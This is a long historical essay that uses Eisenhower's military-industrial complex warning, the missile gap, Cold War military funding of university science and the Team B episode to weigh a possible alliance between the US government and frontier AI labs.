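# The military-industrial complex as a precedent for an alliance between the US government and frontier AI labs

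## Eisenhower's warning and how it can be tested

The military-industrial complex is the armed forces, the firms that supply them, and the officials and legislators who fund both, seen as a group with shared interests. President Dwight D. Eisenhower made the term famous in his televised farewell address on January 17, 1961, when he warned that this group could gain too much power over national policy. People have argued ever since about what he meant and whether the group gained that power.

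The argument bears on artificial intelligence because a similar group could form there. The frontier labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. A state-lab alliance would be a lasting coalition between the US government and some of these labs to make the country dominant in AI. The worry is that such a coalition would work against restraint, meaning a state's choice to limit or forgo a capability it could build. A government can show restraint by signing a treaty, cutting a budget, passing a law or agreeing with other governments on a slower pace. Restraint can also be a mistake, so the arms industry did not necessarily cause bad policy when it defeated restraint.

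### What Eisenhower said

Eisenhower began with the need for weapons. In earlier wars, American factories had switched from civilian goods to arms and back, but he argued that the Cold War left no time for that. The country now kept a permanent arms industry and three and a half million people in its defense establishment, and it spent more on military security each year than the net income of all US corporations. He called the need for this development "imperative" in *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address* (1961), the National Archives' transcript of his reading copy.

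Eisenhower then warned that government had to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex". The words "or unsought" extend the warning to influence that nobody planned. He explained himself six years later in a letter to a Michigan State University professor, which the Eisenhower Foundation summarizes in *Eisenhower Explains the Origins and Meaning of His "Military-Industrial Complex" Warning* (1967). He did not believe that any group in the United States wanted war, but he feared an "identity of interest" in which soldiers, manufacturers and politicians could each have their own reason to favor more arms in peacetime and press for them without conspiring.

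Eisenhower named a second danger, which people quote less often. Research had become so expensive that the federal government paid for a growing share, much of it through the military, and scholars might come to let funding decide what they studied. He also saw the opposite risk, that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite".

Near the end of the speech, Eisenhower called disarmament "a continuing imperative" and admitted to "a definite sense of disappointment" at how little he had achieved on it. He had thus argued both for a large arms industry and for limiting arms, and readers on each side have tended to quote the part they agree with.

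### The drafts and the missing word

Work on the address took twenty months. It began with a memo of May 20, 1959, which Stephen Hess reproduces in *Eisenhower's farewell addresses*. In it Malcolm Moos, a political scientist who served as chief speechwriter, noted that the president wanted to give a ten-minute farewell to Congress and the public, and that the staff should start "dropping ideas into a bin". Moos had two assistants, Hess and a naval officer named Ralph Williams. Hess credits most of the text to Moos and Williams, with large additions and corrections from the president's brother Milton.

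Williams put the theme on paper on October 31, 1960, after talking with Moos about the coming State of the Union message. In his *Memorandum Proposing Themes for President Eisenhower's 1961 State of the Union Address*, Williams (1960) worried that the country now had a permanent arms industry and that senior officers were leaving the services for jobs with defense firms. Schlesinger, in *Drafting History*, quotes the memo's phrase for this industry, a "permanent war-based industry".

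For decades historians had only some of the papers behind Eisenhower's farewell address. Moos's son found the rest while cleaning out a family boathouse in Minnesota, and the Eisenhower Presidential Library released them in December 2010. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Papers shed new light on Eisenhower's farewell address*, they included 21 previously unknown drafts, in addition to eight the library already held. The library's *Farewell Address* guide dates those eight between January 6 and 16, 1961 and notes that they carry the president's own annotations.

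Valoise Armstrong, the archivist who processed the papers, found from the new drafts that the passage had included "military-industrial complex" since its first version. Williams had recalled instead that the phrase began as "war-based industrial complex."

They also bear on a more popular story, that Eisenhower meant to say "military-industrial-congressional complex" and dropped "congressional" to spare Congress. Schlesinger places the longer phrase in "a later iteration". Salisbury (2024), in *Beyond the Iron Triangle*, a doctoral thesis on the complex, places it in the penultimate draft, citing the historian Jeffrey Engel. John Correll, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, writes only that Eisenhower considered it. None of the three quotes the draft or gives its date. HISTORY.com's *Military-Industrial Complex* (2018) cites James Ledbetter, who wrote a book on the speech, as saying that a draft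 from almost a month before delivery already has "military-industrial complex". Someone could still have added "congressional" in January and struck it out again. But with no quoted draft to contradict Armstrong's finding that the familiar phrase was there "all along", the story is probably a legend.

Eisenhower had Congress in mind, whether or not the drafts named it. Williams remembered Eisenhower's outrage at what he called a "cabal" of Air Force officers, aviation lobbyists, trade associations and congressmen with arms plants in their districts.

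### The missile gap

Much of that anger came from a quarrel over Soviet rockets. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Sputnik, the first satellite, followed in October. That December the US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Eisenhower's Democratic critics accused him of letting a "missile gap" open, and they kept up the charge against his party through the 1960 election.

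The forecasts fell, slowly at first. The figures below are for Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961, except the agreed figure in the last row, which is for September 1961.

| Date of estimate | Agreed or CIA figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of the agreed range |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | accepted the agreed figure |

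The true number in mid-1961 was four. That count and the February 1960 forecasts come from a table in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection that Bird and Bird edited and introduced. The August 1960 figures appear in the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 figures appear in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961).

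The agencies got it so wrong partly because they had very little evidence. In August 1960, in the State Department's text of that year's *National Intelligence Estimate*, they conceded that they could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the known test range. They still gave figures for Soviet production and deployment because defense planners needed them. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, dictated a note in February 1961 explaining that his analysts would have preferred to give none. Soviet leaders also deliberately misled them. In February 1959 Premier Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs, and American analysts accepted the claim.

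Self-interest also played a part. The armed services supplied the intelligence on Soviet forces and knew that forecasts of Soviet weapons would affect their share of the budget. Bird and Bird conclude that the most egregious exaggerations came from the Air Force, the service "likely to benefit". Describing a danger as greater than the available evidence supports is called threat inflation.

Budget interest could explain why the Air Force forecast four times as many Soviet launchers as the Army and the Navy in August 1960. It cannot explain why the Army and the Navy, which gained nothing from a large Soviet rocket force, still forecast about twelve times the true number. Moreover, in February 1960 the Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was within the range that everyone else accepted. In the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Howard Stoertz judged that the estimates contributed to the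 crisis but did not cause it. He blamed the Soviet successes of 1957 and the habit of comparing feared Soviet programs with planned American ones.

Eisenhower's own caution prolonged the confusion. At the height of the controversy he stopped U-2 spy plane flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months, partly because the Soviets protested and partly because some in his administration hoped for arms control talks. Photographs from the new CORONA satellites and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, settled the matter in the summer of 1961. The United States had the larger force by then, and probably had since 1959. It had also started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs in reaction to the Soviet launches.

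### A bomber that lost

The B-70 was a very fast, very high-flying nuclear bomber that the Air Force planned as the successor to the B-52. On December 1, 1959, the Pentagon canceled the contracts for the bomber's essential military subsystems and kept only two prototypes, which an Air Force history released by the Department of Defense describes as "mere shells" of the intended weapon. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress the next month that he had technical and tactical reasons for the decision.

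The Air Force Association, a private group close to the Air Force and its suppliers, campaigned to restore the bomber program, which annoyed the administration. In the Congressional Record for 1960, a senator demanded the full weapon system and quoted General Thomas Power on what the country owed the men who would have to fly against Soviet defenses. The columnist Marquis Childs saw this as the work of an "invisible lobby". If there was such a lobby, it failed, because the program never went beyond two prototypes.

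Correll takes the episode as proof that nobody exerted unwarranted influence. It does show that a military service, its contractors and their allies in Congress could press hard for a bomber and lose. It is weaker evidence that the government was exercising restraint. Long-range missiles had priority for defense money in 1959, so the bomber lost largely to another way of delivering the same warheads, which had its own contractors.

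A clearer defeat came in 1963, when the Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty with 80 votes in favor, despite opposition from the Air Force Association. The treaty ended American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

### The iron triangle and the channels of influence

Students of defense politics often explain such fights with a model called the iron triangle. Its corners are the Pentagon, its contractors and the congressional committees that oversee and fund it, and each gives the other two what they need. A committee votes money for a weapon, and the Pentagon spends it with a contractor. The contractor places the work in committee members' states and districts, where they need jobs, and supports their campaigns. Those members defend the weapon the next year, which suits the service that wanted it. None of this requires anyone to lie or break a law, and an outsider who wants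 the weapon canceled has little to offer any of the three.

Salisbury objects that the model is too rigid because the members of the complex and their relations change. Universities mattered more in some decades and a handful of large contractors in others, and technology companies have recently become more important. She adds universities as a fourth party, and sorts the ties among the four into power, money and the movement of people. She also denies that anyone designed the complex, citing its waste and its gaps in capability as evidence. That argument is weak, since contractors can profit from waste. Eisenhower's 1967 letter supports the same conclusion better, because it explains how separate interests could align without a plan.

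Influence can travel through several channels, most of which already worried Eisenhower's staff. The most obvious is contracts and the jobs they bring. Correll reports that by 1958, thirty of the fifty largest industrial corporations did defense work, and Congress made sure the contracts reached home districts across the country. Lobbying is another channel. In June 1959, Eisenhower confirmed to reporters that he had talked with members of Congress about the "munitions lobby", and the advertisements for new weapons in aerospace magazines infuriated him.

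People also carry influence through the revolving door between the military and its contractors. An officer who expects to work for a contractor may go easy on it, and a former officer who already works for one brings old friends and inside knowledge. This was half of Williams's complaint in the October memo. Funded expertise has a less visible influence, because a scientist or analyst who depends on defense money may never ask whether a program should exist. Finally, threat estimates shape what everyone else believes the country needs. They are especially influential in secret matters, because a senator or voter who doubts a classified number cannot check it.

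### Other explanations of arms policy

A weapon that contractors wanted may have been built for other reasons. The simplest is that the danger was real. On this view, the United States armed because the Soviet Union did, and officials made honest mistakes because they lacked information. This explanation fits the missile gap fairly well up to 1961, but less well once satellite evidence was available. All the agencies shared their evidence, according to Stoertz, yet in September 1961 the Air Force still dissented. It estimated that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers, at least twice the number the other agencies accepted.

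A second explanation is that politicians are responding to voters. A representative with an aircraft plant at home will defend it without hearing from a lobbyist, and a candidate who promises a stronger defense may be giving the public what it wants. This explanation is hard to separate from the iron triangle in practice, but the two differ in who acts first. A firm that spreads its subcontracts across many districts to gain votes in Congress is exerting influence, while a legislator who defends a plant that has been there since 1942 is doing the ordinary work of representation.

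Ideology is another possible explanation. In the magazine symposium that includes Schlesinger's article, the political scientist Michael Desch argues that idealism rather than economics drives American militarism. Belief certainly played a part in the missile dispute. General James Walsh, the Air Force's intelligence chief, held that Soviet leaders wanted decisive military superiority and would never settle for deterrence. Anyone who started from that premise would expect more missiles than the photographs could show. Walsh may have been entirely sincere, but the premise also suited the Air Force, so it is difficult to separate the influence of ideology from that of institutional interest.

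Rivalry among the services also explains a good deal, and it complicates the idea of a single complex. The Army and the Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and in 1960 they argued for the lower estimates of Soviet missile numbers. Such competition can expose weak claims, but it can also leave the country paying for several weapons that do the same job.

Defenders of the arms industry go further and argue that critics have hijacked the phrase. Correll's *The "Military-Industrial Complex" Myth* (2004), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, complains that people forget Eisenhower's larger point, which was that the country needed a standing arms industry and that communist aggression had caused the Cold War. It reports that defense took 9.3 percent of national output in 1961 and about 3.1 percent when he wrote, nearly sixty years later. It also cites government auditors, who found that defense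 work in 1966 to 1969 was generally less profitable than commercial work. The magazine belongs to the Air Force Association, which fought for the B-70 and against the test ban, so it is defending its owner's side of an old dispute.

The defenders still have a point about the term "military-industrial complex". Salisbury, who is no advocate for contractors, finds that writers almost always use it as an accusation and seldom define it. The budget figures are weaker evidence. Defense spending's falling share of output may only mean that the economy grew faster than the defense budget, and it doesn't show who shaped the decisions inside that budget. The defenders have a strong case against the most serious accusation, that arms makers start wars, though Eisenhower never made it. An essay from the Hoover Institution finds "scant evidence" that the industry dragged the United States into any war,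 but acknowledges that some of the broader dangers Eisenhower warned about came to pass.

### Three questions

Because there are so many possible causes, the size of a budget or the wealth of a contractor cannot show whether Eisenhower's warning applies. A better test is to ask three questions about each decision. These questions work equally well for an AI company and an aircraft maker.

Testing Eisenhower's warning requires a specific restraint that someone proposed or adopted, such as a spending ceiling, a treaty or the cancellation of a weapon. Without one, a large budget may simply be what the country wanted.

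A test of Eisenhower's warning should identify the people or firms that applied pressure and had something to gain. Because a motive alone supports only a suspicion, the test should also identify what they did, whether they lobbied, hired, donated, paid for research or supplied the threat estimate.

The hardest question is whether the outcome would have been the same without the contractors. Nobody can run the decade again, but comparisons help. If parties with no stake read the same evidence and reached the same view, the contractors' interest explains little. If contractors pushed just as hard in another case and lost, something else probably decided the matter, so the arms industry's defeats are as informative as its victories.

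Eisenhower's last full defense budget suggests that the results of testing his warning may be mixed. In January 1960 he asked Congress for a record $41 billion and signaled that he would authorize no more. Air Force generals and their Senate allies pushed for more, citing mainly the feared Soviet missile force, and later that year he gave way. Time attributed the change partly to the Soviet capture of a U-2 pilot, the collapse of a summit meeting and growing Soviet belligerence, and partly to an election in which every candidate and platform wanted to spend more. Contractors had nothing to do with the capture or the failed summit, and those events alone might have led him to raise the ceiling. The military-industrial complex's influence on the election pressure is harder to rule out, because the missile gap had helped create that pressure, and the forecasts behind the gap came partly from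 the Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers of its own.

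## Military funding of university science, 1945 to 1970

By the time Eisenhower warned that federal money might come to determine what scholars studied, the armed forces and the atomic weapons program had been paying for most American physics for over a decade. This funding could weaken a restraint on weapons programs. A government can make an informed decision against a weapon only if some of the people who understand it are free to advise against it, and between 1945 and 1970 many of those people depended on military money.

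### How wartime contracts became permanent

During the Second World War, thousands of scientists worked on radar, the atomic bomb and other military projects. When they went home in 1945, no civilian agency was ready to support them, because Congress did not create the National Science Foundation (NSF) until 1950. Hashimoto describes how defense agencies filled the gap. The Navy's new Office of Naval Research did the most and allowed many scientists to continue their wartime research at their own universities.

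Defense agencies continued to fund nearly all basic physics after the NSF opened in 1950. David Kaiser (2020) reviewed the historian Paul Forman's funding figures in a lecture at MIT. Funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in about fifteen years from the eve of the war, and defense agencies supplied 96 percent of it in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. Forman's count includes the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian body that ran the nuclear weapons complex.

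Defense also dominated federal research as a whole, taking 80.9 percent of research and development money in 1960, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant for National defense*. Most of that was not university science, since the figure includes weapons development. By 1965 the share had fallen to 50.2 percent because civilian research, led by the space program, had grown fivefold. Defense research had not shrunk.

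A few universities received a great deal of this money. MIT spent $176 million on research in fiscal 1969, and Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon* reports that almost 70 percent of it went through two special laboratories. The Lincoln Laboratory worked on air defense, and the Instrumentation Laboratory had designed a guidance system for the Navy's multiple-warhead Poseidon missile. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) records that Stanford held $16.4 million in military contracts that year, the fourth-largest total of any university.

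Stanford also owned the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which held another $28.7 million. The university had set it up in 1946 to help the regional economy by doing research for businesses. Businesses did not pay enough to cover its costs, and the institute survived its first years on about $600,000 in advances from Stanford. A new director then sought military contracts to make up the shortfall, and revenue rose from $2 million to $10 million in a few years. By 1965 military work brought in nearly two-thirds of SRI's income.

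### Whether the money changed the science

In a 1987 article, Forman argued that military patronage had changed physics itself. He thought physicists had turned from understanding nature toward techniques and devices that the armed services wanted, while believing that they still chose their own problems. His main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser and its microwave forerunner, the maser.

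The field's early history fits his account. Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light* recounts that Einstein set out the physical basis of the laser in 1917, but quantum electronics developed only in the 1950s, with military sponsors involved. While Charles Townes, the maser's inventor, was negotiating an Air Force contract, the Office of Naval Research asked him to organize a conference on the technological uses of the effects he studied. According to Physics Today (1988), the Navy's scientists believed that these techniques were revolutionizing microwave technology. Townes's committee put "Quantum Electronics" in the conference's title to describe a subject on the border between physics and engineering.

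Leslie came to a similar conclusion from the records of MIT and Stanford. He writes that military technologies "defined the critical problems" for postwar scientists and engineers, and that the needs of the national security state set the pattern for engineering education (quoted in Understanding Society, *Science policy and the Cold War*, 2017).

Daniel Kevles takes a more favorable view of this patronage in *Cold war and hot physics*. He agrees that defense agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but he finds that physics flourished and diversified under them. Microelectronics grew, as did high-energy particle physics, which had no obvious use in a weapon. Physicists who could get military money to study particles had evidently kept some aims of their own. Forman's 98 percent is also weaker evidence of distortion because it counts the Atomic Energy Commission's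 spending on particle accelerators as defense money.

Later historians looked at what individual physicists did. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (Isis, 2006) finds that, in Forman's own field, the scientists who built military devices also worked on the foundations of quantum theory. One of them, Marlan Scully, used each kind of work to advance the other. Benjamin Wilson found a similar mixture in nonlinear optics, which he traces to hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. The field's founders moved smoothly between secret research for government contractors and open research at elite universities, according to *Cold War science* (Physics Today, 2016).

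These findings count against the idea that military work crowded out fundamental questions. They do not refute Forman, however, because a sponsor can change a field simply by funding people who already want to study what it finds useful. Stanford students came across this possibility in 1969, when they compiled a file on about a hundred Pentagon contracts at the university. Professors described their work in terms of broad scientific questions, while their sponsors described the same contracts in terms of narrower military uses. According to Leslie, the Army's chief scientist told the students that what counts as basic research depends on who is looking.

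Forman has shown who paid for physics, but not what physicists would have studied without that money. The best evidence would come from comparing similar physicists with different patrons to see whether they chose different problems. Such a comparison is almost impossible for the United States in 1954, when only 2 percent of the money came from anyone else. Physicists in countries with smaller military budgets might serve as a comparison, as might American physicists after the Pentagon withdrew its funding.

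### Protest at MIT and Stanford

The Vietnam War turned this dependence into a political issue. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968) reproduces a statement that fifty senior MIT professors, including the heads of the physics, chemistry and biology departments, signed in December 1968. They called the misuse of scientific knowledge a major threat to the existence of mankind and said that the government's actions in Vietnam had shaken their confidence in its judgment. SACC, a mainly student group, went further and called for a research stoppage on March 4, 1969. It wanted scientists to become a counterweight to the military-industrial complex and objected to specific weapons, including missile defenses and multiple-warhead missiles.

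The faculty persuaded MIT's administration to endorse a day of reflection, and students could either attend it or strike. A review on the history site Bunk argues that this weakened the strike and left the most palatable protest the faculty could devise. The protest did not stop any weapons, but the campaign around it led to the founding of the Union of Concerned Scientists and put pressure on MIT's special laboratories.

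An MIT panel recommended that the laboratories take on more domestic and social research and gradually reduce their secret military work. MIT instead announced in May 1970 that it would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory (The Harvard Crimson, *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*), though it kept the Lincoln Laboratory. The Instrumentation Laboratory, renamed after its founder Charles Stark Draper, became an independent nonprofit corporation on July 1, 1973 (Draper Laboratory 1998). Its work changed little, and years later Wiltshire, in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, found that nuclear guidance systems still dominated its priorities and that many MIT scholars kept their ties to it.

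Stanford's protests ended in much the same way. In April 1969, students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory for nine days, and the academic senate then effectively banned classified research on campus. Leslie reports that 25 staff members left one laboratory for SRI and took $800,000 in contracts with them. Most members of a committee had wanted Stanford to sell SRI with a ban on chemical weapons and counterinsurgency research, but the trustees let SRI separate without restrictions.

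Both universities thus moved military research off campus without ending it. Their professors gained some distance from weapons work, but the laboratories lost the colleagues and students most likely to object to it. Separation may therefore have done little for independent advice at the laboratories, where it was needed most.

### The Mansfield Amendment

In late 1969, Senator Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, added a clause to the defense authorization act that barred the Pentagon from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The Pentagon first replied that it expected no new kind of review. Mansfield answered that Congress did not enact "futile gestures", and Physics Today (1970) reports that David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, then promised to end any project that failed the test.

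The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research* that the services had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. Of these, 220 involved $8.8 million from that fiscal year, about 2 percent of the research budget. The services stopped studies of nuclear physics, abstract mathematics and social protest. The Navy ended fourteen years of research on preventing tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough for it to matter.

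The Pentagon gave its reviewers no common standard, so the results depended on who did the reviewing. Army headquarters restored half of the 28 projects its field offices had rejected. The Navy's first reviewers rejected five of 200 general physics projects, and the final review raised the total to 47.

Even the 2 percent overstates what the amendment did by itself. President Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, said the Pentagon's budget for university research was already about $20 million lower than the year before. He guessed in Physics Today's *DuBridge, McElroy, Daddario Comment on Budget Prospects* (1970) that the amendment affected about $5 million of that. The Air Force said it had used the amendment mainly to choose where to cut its budget, according to Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970). At Stanford, *Department of Defense R&D in the University* found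 no significant change in the kind of work the Pentagon sponsored, because most contracts already met the test.

Pentagon funding of university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026). The amendment cannot directly account for this decline, because it disqualified only 2 percent of one year's money. *Retreating from Science* attributes the decline to political pressures, which may include the mood that produced the amendment. Defense still took about half of all federal research money in 1975, so the Pentagon had mostly withdrawn from university research rather than from research in general.

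Gross and colleagues find that the number of university scientists fell after the withdrawal, as did the output of PhDs and research. Young scientists with Pentagon funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Mansfield's clause restricted Pentagon funding without securing a replacement. The NSF asked for more money to take on some of the displaced work, but its director said that those projects would get no special treatment.

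### Whether dependence silenced scientists

The military services wanted research and trained people, and university administrators and laboratory directors wanted contracts, so all of them had an interest in keeping the arrangement. There is little sign that any of them set out to quiet critics, at least before the protests. In 1970, however, the House Armed Services Committee considered denying defense research money to universities where students disrupted speakers. The measure would have made that money depend on a university's control of its protesters, though the committee described it as a defense of academic freedom.

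Dependence on military funding did not silence everyone. The professors who signed the 1968 statement worked at one of the universities most reliant on the Pentagon, and some ran its science departments. Kevles notes that in the 1950s the scientists with access to the White House helped speed up the missile program. The military was a major funder in both periods, so funding alone cannot explain the difference. The Soviet threat is a plausible reason for the earlier cooperation, and the signers cited Vietnam as a reason for their dissent.

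Secrecy probably constrained advice more directly than funding did. William Rambo, who defended Stanford's classified contracts, said that nearly all the faculty and a third of the students in its electronics laboratories held security clearances. He meant to reassure people that little was hidden on campus. But someone with a clearance may know why a weapon will fail and be unable to tell the public.

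It is also unclear whether the country would have had more independent experts without military money. Kaiser shows that the number of physics PhDs grew twice as fast after the war as the number in all other fields combined, and defense agencies paid for most of the research those students joined. A civilian patron of the same size might have trained as many people and left them freer, but Congress never funded the NSF on that scale. The military-industrial complex therefore both helped create the supply of experts and made them dependent on military money. The evidence that it reduced the amount of advice against weapons is weak.

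### From Pentagon money to company money

Artificial intelligence research also began with military funding. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) opened a computing office in 1962 under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. The office gave large grants to a few university groups and let them decide much of what to study. These grants paid for the growth of the early AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, credits the agency's funding and collaboration with laying the foundations of computing and the internet. ARPA interpreted the Mansfield Amendment more loosely than the military services did and disqualified none of its projects. GAO questioned several of them, including a computing project of nearly $9.6 million that it thought was closer to the NSF's work.

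Companies have since become the main funders of American research and development. The federal government now pays for less than a fifth of it, War on the Rocks reports, though the Pentagon is still the largest federal funder of engineering. In frontier AI, companies pay to train the leading models and own or rent the data centers that run them. The Pentagon is now a customer and, by the Bulletin's count, earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for work with nine AI firms, a small part of its budget of nearly $1 trillion.

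A physicist in 1955 depended on a government office that wanted good weapons but did not profit from selling them. An AI researcher who wants to study a frontier model often needs access from the company that sells it, and the best-paid jobs in the field are at such companies, so an independent expert now has to be independent of them. Congress could restrict the Pentagon's research grants in 1969 because it controlled the money. It does not control companies' own research budgets, though it could pay for public computing power or require companies to give outside researchers access to their models.

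Competition among the labs gives company funding one advantage over the Cold War system. A researcher who criticizes one lab may find work at another, or in government. An alliance between the government and the labs would weaken that protection, because the government would then share the labs' stake in the systems its own experts were supposed to judge.

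## Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger, 1976 to 1981

Advisers who argued for or against a weapon had to know what the Soviet Union was building and why, and nearly all of them depended on the CIA and the other intelligence agencies for that information. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, study its secret evidence and write a rival account of Soviet aims. Three of the panelists also took leading roles in the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that campaigned for more arms and against a treaty to limit them.

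Both groups opposed détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union through summit meetings, trade and arms control. President Gerald Ford had inherited it from Richard Nixon. SALT II, a treaty from the second round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, would have set equal limits on the two countries' long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. President Jimmy Carter signed it in June 1979, but he needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it.

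### How the CIA accepted a rival panel

Every year the intelligence agencies agreed on a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a professor at the University of Chicago, accused the CIA of systematically underestimating Soviet missile deployments, and other conservatives made the same accusation. Anne Cahn, who went to court in 1992 to obtain the Team B papers, describes the dispute in an article in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (1994).

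The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private citizens who reviewed the agencies' work, requested the rival panel. Its members included the physicist Edward Teller and John Foster, a former head of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. In August 1975 the board's chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to Ford. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted with the unanimous support of the agency chiefs, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). Cahn quotes George Carver, one of Colby's officials, who observed that Foster and Teller disagreed with the existing estimates and warned that the plan could look like a search for conclusions "more compatible with their thinking".

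The board asked again in April 1976. By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby, and Ford was competing for the Republican nomination against Ronald Reagan, who was telling voters that Ford had let the country slip into second place. Bush's top analysts advised against the experiment, but he checked with the White House and approved it on May 26 with the note "Let her fly!!"

Bush then let members of the advisory board, who had complained about the estimates, help select the people who would review them. The reviewers were divided into three panels. One studied Soviet low-altitude air defenses, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third Soviet strategic objectives. People usually mean the third panel when they speak of Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its members included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Daniel Graham, a retired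 general who had run the Pentagon's intelligence agency.

In their declassified report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panelists wrote that the organizers had deliberately picked people with "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies held. Their instructions were to decide whether a good case existed that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and therefore more threatening, than the estimates implied. No panel was assigned to find out whether Soviet aims were more modest. The panelists had at most twelve weeks, which they admitted was too little.

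### What the panel argued

Pipes and his colleagues first criticized the CIA's method. Satellites and listening devices could show the CIA what weapons the Soviet Union had, but not what its leaders wanted them for. Analysts who never discussed Soviet motives openly would still make assumptions about them, and the panel thought they assumed the Soviets had the same motives as Americans, a habit it called "mirror-imaging". Most Americans thought of nuclear war as mutual suicide, for example, so the analysts supposed that Soviet leaders wanted missiles only to deter an attack.

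The panel read Soviet history, military writings and official speeches and came to a different view. It concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, wanted superiority, and saw détente and arms talks as ways to compete with the United States. It pointed to Soviet bomb shelters and more than 700 facilities hardened against nuclear attack. It warned that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983, an idea Reagan's supporters later made famous as the "window of vulnerability".

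The warning about mirror-imaging was sound, but the panel's account of Soviet motives rested on evidence that could support other conclusions. For example, a government that fears an attack will also build shelters. The panel cited a textbook by an eighteenth-century Russian commander as proof of an offensive spirit and translated its title as "science of conquest". Raymond Garthoff, a specialist at the Brookings Institution, replied that the title means the science of winning, which every army studies. The historian John Prados, writing alongside Cahn, objects that the panel made unsupported judgments itself after condemning the CIA for doing so.

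Team B's treatment of missing evidence was worse. American missile submarines were safe as long as the Soviet navy could not find them. Since the 1960s Soviet researchers had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines without listening for them, but American intelligence had seen no such system in service. The obvious explanation was that the research had failed, but the panel found the absence "difficult to understand" after so much spending and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems. It did not count the failure to find a detector as evidence against the threat, even though finding one would have confirmed it.

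The panel presented this only as a possibility. It mainly complained that the agencies had ruled out Soviet success for ten years while admitting how little they knew about the research. It reasonably asked for a review by scientists with no stake in the answer.

### The forecasts and what happened

The panel's forecasts are easier to judge than its claims about Soviet intentions. The later findings below come from Cahn, Prados and testimony by congressional auditors.

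| Subject | Team B's view in 1976 | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 in 1984 |
| Missile accuracy | The agencies had underestimated Soviet progress | In the mid-1980s the agencies halved their accuracy estimate for the most dangerous missiles |
| Anti-submarine weapons | New detection systems might already be in service | Auditors found American submarines at sea essentially invulnerable |
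| Military spending | The civilian economy would not hold back strategic forces | Weapons purchases were almost flat from 1976 to 1981 |

The Backfire was a new Soviet bomber, with only about twenty in service in 1976. The panel was right that the Soviets would build many more, but it expected more than twice the number that Cahn reports. Missile accuracy mattered more, because the window of vulnerability depended on Soviet missiles being accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their underground silos. Prados argues that the window vanished once the agencies revised their figures. The separate panel on accuracy had studied this question in detail, and in 1978 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence judged the exchanges with the two technical panels the most rewarding part of the exercise. A productive argument between experts evidently did not guarantee the right answer.

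The panel started its analysis of military spending from a real mistake by the CIA. New evidence, including testimony from someone who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970, showed that the budget was twice the American estimate. The panel inferred that Soviet leaders could afford whatever they wanted. But Cahn points out that the agencies had not changed their counts of Soviet troops, tanks and missiles. If the same forces cost twice as much, Soviet industry was less efficient than the CIA had thought and the burden on the economy was heavier, which should have made limits on spending more likely. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, told Congress in 1983 that Soviet weapons purchases had been flat, when the American buildup was already well under way.

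All four errors made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was. George Keegan, the Air Force's intelligence chief, who briefed the panel, made a similar mistake. He identified a site in Soviet Central Asia as a test center for nuclear-powered beam weapons, but it turned out to be for testing rocket engines. Still, the regular agencies did not see the Soviet Union's economic decline clearly either, so Team B's failure here was partly shared.

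### The case for outside challenge

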